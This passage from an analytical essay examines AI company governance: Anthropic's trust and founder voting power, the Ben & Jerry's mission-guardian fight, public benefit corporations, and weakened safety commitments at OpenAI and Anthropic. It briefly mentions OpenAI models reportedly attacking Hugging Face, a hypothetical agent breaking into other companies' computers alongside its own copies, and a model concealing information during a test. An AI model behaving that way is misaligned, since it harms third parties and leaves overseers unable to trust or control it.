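2. If some of those directors refuse to act, the trustees remove them and elect others.
3. Four of the seven directors vote to dismiss the chief executive and appoint a successor.

In early October 2026, the third step could easily have failed. The trust had three of the six sitting directors: Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis. The other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. An even split would have left the chief executive in place. The certificate then in force let him break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in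 a vote on his own job. The trustees would have had to fill Kreps's seat first.

Amodei would keep a good deal of influence even if he were dismissed as chief executive. The trustees have no say over the three other board seats, so he could stay on the board while his successor ran the company, for as long as the founders' votes supported him. He would probably also keep his vote in Founder LLC, unless its rules exclude founders who no longer work for the company.

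The staff could resist too, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, many of whom own shares. They could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, but had to wait up to 180 days to sell much of the rest. Employees whose savings are mostly in shares they can't yet sell have good reason to fear a public fight over the chief executive.

The trustees would be better placed than OpenAI's directors were in one respect, because investors could not force a reversal within days by refusing to put in more money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. That is nearly twice the $69.8 billion it has to pay on its purchases and leases within twelve months.

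### If the founders want to override the trust

Suppose the trust's directors keep blocking a model that the founders consider safe. Removing the trust reportedly takes all seven founders, so any one of them could stop the attempt. This protects the trust well if the founders disagree about the model, but does little if they agree. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Reuters describes them as a close-knit group that has stayed united in the five years since they founded the company, and some of them have known each other for more than a decade.

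The founders would also need support from other shareholders. If their own 50.1% counted towards the required majority, they would meet this second condition automatically, so either their Class F share doesn't count in that vote or the employees have a separate say. thezvi's summary suggests the latter, since he writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees". The Class E shares, which vote only on special matters, would be an obvious way to give employees that role.

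Anthropic allocates Class E shares almost entirely according to how much stock employees have pledged to charity. This gives the most say to people who have given up much of their personal gain, who may therefore be less tempted to put the share price ahead of safety. But an employee who has pledged $10 million of stock to fight malaria could still care a lot about the price, because a lower price would leave less money for bed nets.

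The trustees would have some defence if the founders' plan required a change to the certificate of incorporation. The board would have to approve the change first, and the trustees could replace any Class T director willing to vote for it. But if the mechanism is in the trust agreement, as loops inferred, the founders may not need the board's approval.

Anthropic would still be a PBC afterwards. Its filing also covers the possibility that the Class T stock passes to someone not bound by the mission. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But that duty leaves much to the directors' judgement, and without the trust, nobody independent of investors and management would choose them.

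### If most of the founders leave

The founders' voting power can outlast the departure of four of them. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a Lebanese news site's account of the final prospectus, a 450-day transition begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without paying for it, 540 days (about 18 months) after the process began. The dissolution of Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

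Control could become quite concentrated before then. If three founders remained and a majority still decided, two of them, possibly the Amodei siblings, would direct 50.1% of the general vote. If only two remained and they disagreed, that share would generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, which is the reported rule when the founders fail to reach a majority.

Once the Class F share is gone, the employees' Class E shares expire too, and Class A shareholders decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board then divides into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. KSL notes that companies once favoured this method to stop hostile takeovers and that most large American companies have since abandoned it. At Anthropic, it would prevent investors from replacing all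 of their directors at once.

The trust would keep its seats and become the most powerful body in the company, and thezvi expects it to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees' independence would then matter more, but it is hard to say how secure they would be. Removing the trust requires seven founders to agree, which makes little sense when one or two are left. If only the remaining founders count, each departure makes the trust easier to remove. If all seven must still agree, one founder's death could make removal almost impossible, however badly the trustees behaved.

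### Protected from investors, answerable to whom?

Anthropic says it gave the founders so many votes because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing that Reuters saw. They have some claim to that role, since they left OpenAI over safety, and under the new structure a hedge fund that wants faster releases can't vote them out. Anthropic told investors that the arrangement could also make an unwelcome merger or takeover bid more difficult. If somebody has to hold this much power, seven founders are probably safer than one. SpaceX, by comparison, concentrated control in Elon Musk when it listed its shares.

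The founders, however, have a financial interest in the share price. Each owns between 241 and 246 million Class A shares, including some stock options, according to Financial Express. At the offer price, each stake is worth roughly $20 billion. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion. The 2023 design relied on trustees who would gain nothing from a higher share price. In 2026 Anthropic protected itself from outside investors by giving the decisive general vote to its seven founders, who are themselves very large shareholders.

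Outside investors sometimes push for more caution. The Straits Times article mentions Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. If those shareholders could have won a vote, Meta might have acted sooner. Anthropic's founders could defeat a similar proposal about dangerous models even if every other shareholder supported it.

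Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Anthropic gave the trust this power to make the board less dependent on stockholders, but it has also allowed Amodei a formal role in board nominations, although presumably not for the trust's seats.

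Anthropic's board still faces commercial pressure despite its protection from shareholders. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If the board held back Anthropic's best model for a year, the company would still have to meet those commitments, competitors would keep releasing models, and employees would still want their shares to rise. The structure does make it easier for a determined board to accept such losses, because investors can't remove most of the directors for doing so.

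A board can be determined without being accountable. The trustees choose their successors, the founders vote among themselves, and each group has some power over the other. That is better than leaving everything to one executive. But if both groups agree on a reckless plan, neither has a reason to use its power, and the people who would bear the risk have no vote in either. Anthropic describes the trust as "intended to operate" independently, which fairly describes the design but doesn't guarantee how the trustees will behave.

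### What the trustees can know

The trustees can intervene only if they learn that something has gone wrong. Anthropic has to notify them before certain actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. A worrying test result or a shortened evaluation may involve no change in ownership or control, so the trustees would probably have to hear about it from directors, executives or a whistleblower. They have no power comparable to an attorney general's power to demand a charity's documents.

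The trustees' expertise is a separate problem. Two of the first five were the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has since left and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and Jason Matheny, who ran the policy research organisation RAND. The other three came from global health and philanthropy. Neil Buddy Shah, also from global health, chairs the trust, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. thezvi concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

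That criticism would matter less if the trustees had elected directors who could judge the technical evidence for them. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, both hold seats that the trust fills. Narasimhan runs a company that can't sell a drug until regulators have reviewed its trials, which is useful experience for someone who may have to hold back a product. Liddell knows how the White House works. But neither is an AI researcher, and the director who knows the technology best is the chief executive. If staff disagreed about whether a model had concealed information during a test, both men would have to rely on someone else's reading of the results.

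The committee has only two of the board's seven members, so unless the board has given it the power to halt a release, it has to persuade at least two other directors to do so. OpenAI's MOU with California's attorney general gives some protection to the OpenAI committee's power to halt releases, but a committee that Anthropic's board set up for itself has no such outside protection.

A trustee doesn't need to know how to run safety tests. Hospital trustees rarely know how to perform surgery, but they can read infection rates and hire an outside surgeon to investigate a run of deaths. Anthropic's trustees could similarly rely on the outside evaluators whom the company has agreed to let work inside it. Having those evaluators report to the trustees as well as to management would help the trustees judge safety more than another eminent appointment would, because they could hear about a dangerous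 result from someone whose job doesn't depend on the chief executive.

### How the trustees have used their power

A public clash with management would be the clearest sign that the trustees are independent. For example, they might remove a director who voted for an unsafe release, or publish advice that the company had rejected. Anthropic dropped a demanding promise when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, so the trustees' advice on that rewrite would be especially informative.

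The appointments are weaker evidence that the trust is independent of management. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are experienced and have careers outside Anthropic, so they can probably risk annoying its founders. But trustees who wanted to please management might have chosen the same three people. Their appointments will become good evidence only when they have to vote on something the founders oppose.

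The empty board seat is more revealing. After Kreps resigned in May 2026, the trust's directors held three of the six filled seats, one short of a majority. The seat was still vacant on 7 October, by which time Anthropic had prepared its share sale and the founders' new voting rights. The trustees may simply have taken their time to find someone without a conflict of interest, which loops presumes is why Kreps left. Their three directors may also have supported the company's plans, in which case a fourth would have changed nothing. But electing directors is the trustees' main power, and they left it partly unused for more than four months while the company was deciding who would control it.

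## How have mission protections fared at other companies?

Anthropic's trustees have not publicly opposed its management, so outsiders can only guess how a conflict between them would end. At Ben & Jerry's, independent directors with a duty to protect the company's social mission have fought its owners in public since 2021. The first of those owners had accepted the directors' written rights, but none of those directors is still on the board.

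### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and became known for their progressive politics as well as their ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever accepted a board it would not control. The table, based on Fried and Reiter's clause-by-clause account, shows how the two sides divided the powers.

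| Matter | Who decided | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finances and operations | Unilever, through a chief executive it appointed | Unilever could not prevent the board from fulfilling its obligations |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" | New objectives had to be consistent with the company's historical mission |
| Use of the brand name | The board could block the chief executive's decisions | The board had to conclude reasonably that a decision would damage the brand's essential integrity |
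| Charitable giving | The board divided the money among causes | The company had to keep giving for only ten years |
| Seats on the board | Nine independent directors chose their own successors | Unilever filled the other two seats |

The staff all worked for the chief executive, so the board could object to the company's actions but had nobody to carry out its own decisions.

For two decades this seemed to work. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that closing it would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept it open. If their account is right, the mission clause influenced a decision that Unilever could have called purely operational. The two sides kept their disagreements private, though the directors sometimes considered suing.

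### The boycott and the first lawsuit

In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. This was hard because Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell in one area while it sells in others. A year later, the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. On the chief executive's instructions, the announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had wanted a statement without that promise, but they did not control the company's website. They complained to NBC News.

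At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by handing over the Israeli business, including the rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic. The directors sued in July, arguing that Unilever had no authority to do this without them.

The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order to prevent one. A federal judge still refused to issue an emergency order that August because he thought the harm the directors feared was too speculative.

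The directors won some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent, not to be unreasonably withheld. In 2023 it also promised $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers. But when Mittal chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, Unilever withheld consent, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable.

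### How the owners replaced the directors

The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of censoring Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza and later about President Trump, and of forcing out a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

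The directors' opponents controlled the money. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity it had given about $5 million a year, and said the trustees were resisting an audit. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever spun off its ice cream brands that December into the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake.

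The merger agreement protected the directors against dismissal. In a court filing, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026) quoted the clause under which Unilever "shall not" remove an independent director unless most of the independent directors ask for it in writing. Magnum got around this by changing the bylaws, the company's internal rules, to limit directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had gone by January 2026, and that the two who remained had links to the owners.

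Magnum told Marrow that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement and standard corporate governance". Term limits are common, and under Britain's corporate governance code a director's independence becomes doubtful after nine years. But Magnum applied the limit to directors who were suing its former parent. If an owner can set new conditions for serving on a board, a ban on dismissing directors protects them very little.

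On 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the claims and part of an eighth, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf. As reported, the ruling was about who may bring these claims, so it doesn't settle whether Unilever censored anyone. The judge let several claims about corporate control and money continue, according to Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026).

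The ruling exposed a weakness in the original design. Unilever's contract was with Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever owned as soon as the deal closed. The directors had a duty to protect the mission, but the right to enforce the agreement belonged to the company, which would have had to sue its own owner. A clause letting the directors sue in their own names, with Unilever paying for their lawyers, would have avoided most of this problem.

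Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the company had improperly appointed them to weaken the mission's independence, while a spokesperson said the appointments provided "the right governance as per the merger agreement". *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have experience in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. They appear qualified, but they will be more convincing as guardians of the mission if they publicly refuse a request from Magnum.

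The company hasn't given up activism. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a spokesperson listed recent stands on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees, along with a campaign called "Fudge Fascism". The list is reasonable evidence against Cohen's claim that the brand now shies away from criticising the Trump administration, but it doesn't include Gaza, which was at the centre of the fight with Unilever. Magnum may be willing to support causes its customers like while avoiding the one that caused its former parent the most trouble.

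Ben & Jerry's founders have since discussed buying the brand from Magnum and giving employees shares in it. Magnum replied that the brand "is not for sale", according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter use the case to warn investors and regulators about AI companies. They call people "guardians" if they can override investors for the sake of a mission and choose their own successors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

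1. A company appoints guardians because it wants to benefit society and doesn't trust directors chosen by investors to do so.
2. Benefiting society is an open-ended goal, so the company can't tie guardians' pay to their success in the way it can tie a manager's pay to profits.
3. Investors can't dismiss the guardians, and nobody else whom they are meant to represent can either.
4. People with neither incentives nor a supervisor may give in to commercial pressure, but they may also take drastic action at other people's expense.
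5. Drastic action can harm investors and also set back the mission, as the guardians themselves understand it.

Most critics expect a company's mission guardians to yield because the company needs investors' money, partners' computing power and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they add a second risk, which they call "Ben & Jerry's risk": the chance that guardians hurt both the investors and the mission. Their examples are Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. They predict that few companies will deliberately appoint guardians whom investors can't remove.

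The fourth step is the most useful part of the argument. Independence from investors doesn't give anyone good judgement, though people who worry about AI safety tend to assume that more of it is always better. But the argument relies on the fifth step to describe what happened at Ben & Jerry's, and the evidence there is more mixed than the paper suggests.

### Testing the argument on the ice cream case

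The boycott plainly harmed Unilever, but it is hard to say by how much. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a very short period. They acknowledge that it published disappointing results at around the same time, and the headline of the article they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive later left, but the Reuters headline they cite links his departure to a failed deal with the drug maker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales are better evidence of harm, because the plaintiffs and the funds said they were reacting to the boycott.

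The claim that the directors defeated their own purpose is stronger. They wanted to end the sales, but Zinger went from a licensee whose contract was about to expire to an owner who can sell the ice cream indefinitely. He did not get the rights to the English brand name, so the directors achieved a little of the distance they wanted, though much less than they had announced.

However, Unilever caused that result by overriding the directors. Their allies could fairly reply that the directors had too little power, because a board with real control of the trademark could have stopped the transfer. Fried and Reiter partly concede this in a footnote, suggesting that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. On that reading, the case warns more about guardians announcing something they can't carry out than about guardians having unlimited power.

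Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott went beyond the mission. They describe the historical mission as exclusively about sustainability, charity and the ingredients of ice cream, and point out that the company's articles of incorporation call it "nonpartisan". But the same sentence in the articles includes the aim to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". A director who considered the settlements unjust could sincerely rely on those words. The fault probably lies in the drafting, since under the articles the directors were supposed to fight injustice everywhere without taking sides.

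The events since December 2025 fit neither theory well. The directors did not yield to the owner, as the usual critics would have expected them to, and by then they were mostly defending their own positions. Magnum changed the rules and waited for them to leave. Fried and Reiter, who published before the August ruling, noted that the legality of the changes was disputed and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. If the courts uphold Magnum's changes, the directors were never as independent as the argument assumes, and the case is better evidence that investors can eventually defeat guardians than that guardians are uncontrollable.

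Fortune (2026) summed up the three companies with such guardians as one spectacular failure, one meltdown and one, Anthropic, that had just filed to sell shares. That count excludes companies where a mission and investors have coexisted for much longer. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to run a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the Danish drug maker and pays for medical research. Fried and Reiter have a good reason to leave these companies out. A school and a research fund both need the company to make money, so the guardians of these companies seldom have to choose between profit and mission.

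### Etsy's certificate and xAI's legal form

Many companies rely on a certification instead of guardians to protect their mission. B Lab, a private nonprofit, awards B Corp certification by scoring companies on how they treat workers, customers, communities and the environment. It can withdraw the certificate if a company falls short, but it can't sue the directors or stop a decision. By contrast, a PBC's purpose legally binds its directors, and qualifying stockholders can sue to enforce it. A company can have the certificate, the legal form, both or neither.

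Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and went public in 2015. B Lab's rules then required it to become a PBC to stay certified. In 2017, after pressure from an activist investor and a change of chief executive, Etsy announced that it would let the certification lapse. Changing its legal form would have been difficult, since Delaware still required a two-thirds vote. But Etsy had displayed the label for five years and gave it up when keeping it meant accepting a legal duty. This shows that a company commits to much more by changing its legal form than by getting certified, though it doesn't prove that Etsy treated its sellers or workers worse afterwards.

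A company can also drop the legal form. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024. The company had not announced the change, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. Nothing suggests that xAI broke the law, because a benefit corporation may become an ordinary one if enough of its stockholders agree. But the public learned of the change more than a year later, whereas Etsy's loss of a private certificate made the news immediately. Although the legal form binds a company more tightly than a certificate does, outsiders have to check the state register to notice that a company has dropped it.

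### Do public benefit corporations behave differently?

There is little systematic evidence on how mission protections have fared. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon studied almost 300 Delaware PBCs that had raised private investment. They measured who invested, how much and at what stage, and found that venture capital firms were quite willing to back PBCs. This matters to founders who fear that PBC status will scare off investors. But the study doesn't show whether those companies treated anyone better, and investors could equally have been willing because they expected PBC status to change very little.

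Many states require benefit corporations to publish a regular report on the good they do. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the companies he checked had complied. Most were small and new, so some may not have known about the rule. The result is still discouraging, because publishing a report costs far less than giving up a profitable product.

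A better study would match PBCs with ordinary companies of similar size in the same industry and compare, say, their safety recalls, pollution or layoffs. Founders who choose to form a PBC may already be more public-spirited, so researchers would also have to separate the founders' influence from the law's, perhaps by following companies before and after they changed their legal form.

Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price for its stockholders. The law firm Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) reports that a judge exempted the directors of a PBC called MPower Financing from this rule. It describes the ruling as the first to address how the rule fits with PBC directors' duty to balance interests. The ruling supports Gadinis's argument about Twitter that a PBC's board may turn down a high offer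 from an unsuitable buyer, though it is unclear how many boards would.

### Companies that need enormous amounts of capital

Some companies avoid the conflict by having no outside investors. Fried and Reiter give the examples of Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, each controlled by an entity with a mission. This is hardly an option for a company that wants hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and data centres. Hershey's approach, in which profits support a school, suits the part of OpenAI's nonprofit that gives out grants, since higher profits mean more to give away. It fits less well for a committee that may have to forgo profits by halting a lucrative model.

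AI investors would also find it harder than Unilever did to cut ties with a company's guardians. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, so Unilever could separate itself from the brand's directors by spinning off its ice cream business. An investor in OpenAI or Anthropic owns a share of the business that the guardians supervise. If the guardians hold back the company's best model, the investor can sell at a loss or fight the decision. Companies that must keep raising money are particularly vulnerable to such a fight, because investors can put pressure on them without suing, by refusing to fund the next data centre.

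An AI company's mission is also more closely tied to its product. Ending sales in a settlement did not make the ice cream safer, and Unilever's shareholders had no financial reason to support it. If guardians block a model that helps criminals break into banks, they may save investors from lawsuits and a government backlash. Guardians and investors should therefore agree more often about AI than they did about ice cream. They are most likely to disagree when a danger is uncertain and would mostly affect other people, or when a rival is about to release a similar model anyway. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, competitors will take up whatever those companies abandon, and the public will gain little.

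Ben & Jerry's dependence on its owner is relevant to AI companies, although the sums are very different. Any AI company's guardians need their own money, a right to sue that management can't take away, and control over the rules that decide who may serve. OpenAI's nonprofit can at least rely on California's attorney general, who can sue without the company's permission. Whether Anthropic's guardians have these protections depends partly on the unpublished trust agreement. A nine-year limit on service could matter more than any statement of purpose, depending on which document contains it.

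## Do voluntary safety promises hold when they become costly?

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's at least had a contract they could try to enforce in court. Most safety promises in the AI industry are voluntary, so a company that announces it will fund a team or follow a policy can later change its mind without anyone's permission. Keeping such a promise is easy when it requires little sacrifice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made promises that later risked tying up scarce chips, delaying a model or ruling out a customer.

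### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use enormous computing power to multiply that system's work. OpenAI therefore pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), where compute means processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips.

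OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI allocated compute every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between allocations, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

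The pledge's wording makes a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the final year. It is also unclear who was to receive the compute, because OpenAI pledged it in one sentence to the new team's effort and in another to the whole problem of controlling superintelligence, on which it expected "many teams to contribute". OpenAI could therefore try to count work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. It does not appear to have published any figures, so outsiders can't check whether it kept the pledge.

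The pledge was also for a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's capacity doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25% of the total by July 2027, when the four years end. The pledge therefore required the largest share of capacity at the beginning, when executives were turning down the team's requests.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. At the time, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that he would fix it. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

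The sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting compute. Five said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the promise depended heavily on Sutskever, who voted for the removal and never returned to work at OpenAI. Several sources thought nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about chips. A written allocation of a set amount each quarter would have been harder to refuse than a request from a colleague who had fallen out of favour.

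Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. That is reasonable, since researchers may well learn more from experiments on real systems. But OpenAI had already described superintelligence as a future problem when it made the pledge, and a change of research strategy in May 2024 doesn't explain why the team was short of resources before then.

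### Does OpenAI still have a Preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for testing models for catastrophic risks. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to a different research role in 2024.

The Financial Times dated the disputed break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team to the end of July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The reported reason was "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical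 risks, and for self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

The two accounts agree on more than they seem to. Constantin notes that nobody disputes the basic arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job over it. She concluded that no single team now has an overall view of the work, but she published before asking OpenAI for comment, and OpenAI has since named Jain as the person all of this work reports to.

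OpenAI's arrangement could help because a biologist who works alongside other biologists may notice a weakness that a general risk team would miss. But some threats involve more than one specialty. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and coordinates with hundreds of copies of itself is a problem of both cybersecurity and autonomy, and each specialist might expect the other to handle it. Whether Jain has staff to combine the specialists' findings matters more than whether they are called the Preparedness team.

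Some evidence suggests that the work continued, since Jain explained in September why OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The departures are more worrying, because OpenAI could hardly keep its promise to test its models and contain the risks without enough experienced people, even if it could do so without a separate team. ETV Bharat lists the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar among those who had recently left.

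### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to apply stricter safeguards to models that reached certain capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

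The policy did influence at least one launch. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, after evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold, and later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. About a week before the launch, however, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer covered model theft by some insiders.

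Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the earlier versions, using the policy's text and Anthropic's description of what it replaced.

| | Versions from 2023 to 2025 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic delays only under conditions that depend partly on its competitors |
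| How safe must its models be? | Risk must be acceptable, whatever other developers do | Anthropic follows its own plans and recommends stricter measures for the whole industry |
| What does a dangerous capability trigger? | A set of required safeguards, though Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined | Planned safeguards, and a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety |
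| How firm are the targets for new safeguards? | They are conditions for continuing | Many are public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not consider "hard commitments" |
| What must it publish? | Less systematic reports | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The difference is clearest for AI that can do AI research. The policy sets a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that a developer that reaches it make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. It also recommends that the developer be able to stop its own chief executive from getting around the rules on use. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its AI development, search them for signs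 of trouble, and publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. Anthropic does not guarantee that these steps would be enough. The old policy required a pause if safeguards were inadequate, whereas Anthropic has now promised to explain the gap in its Risk Reports.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone can make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the most careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

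When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy, it also said that its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, a more powerful model is usually available.

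Anthropic's third reason was that the hardest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time such protection was needed, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Announcing the change was more honest than keeping the old structure and defining the higher levels so loosely that the company would always comply.

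Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". This weakens the accusation that Anthropic broke its word, but it also confirms that nobody outside the company could have made it keep the promise.

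### What the reasons leave out

Any leading AI company can use the argument against pausing alone. OpenAI's researchers presumably also think the world is better off with their company in the lead, and if every developer reasons this way, none will stop first. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than whichever company would overtake it. That may be true, but the promise to pause was one of the main reasons outsiders had to believe it.

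OpenAI and Google were already racing to release chatbots when Anthropic wrote the first version, so a promise to pause that held only without competitors would have meant little from the start. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless developers press on, "has not yet arisen". The company therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done in that situation, but the company now has more freedom to continue.

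Anthropic's difficulty with testing models doesn't clearly support the change either. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a company can treat the doubt as a reason to wait. Anthropic did something like this in 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. It changed course because it expected caution to be a greater burden at higher levels.

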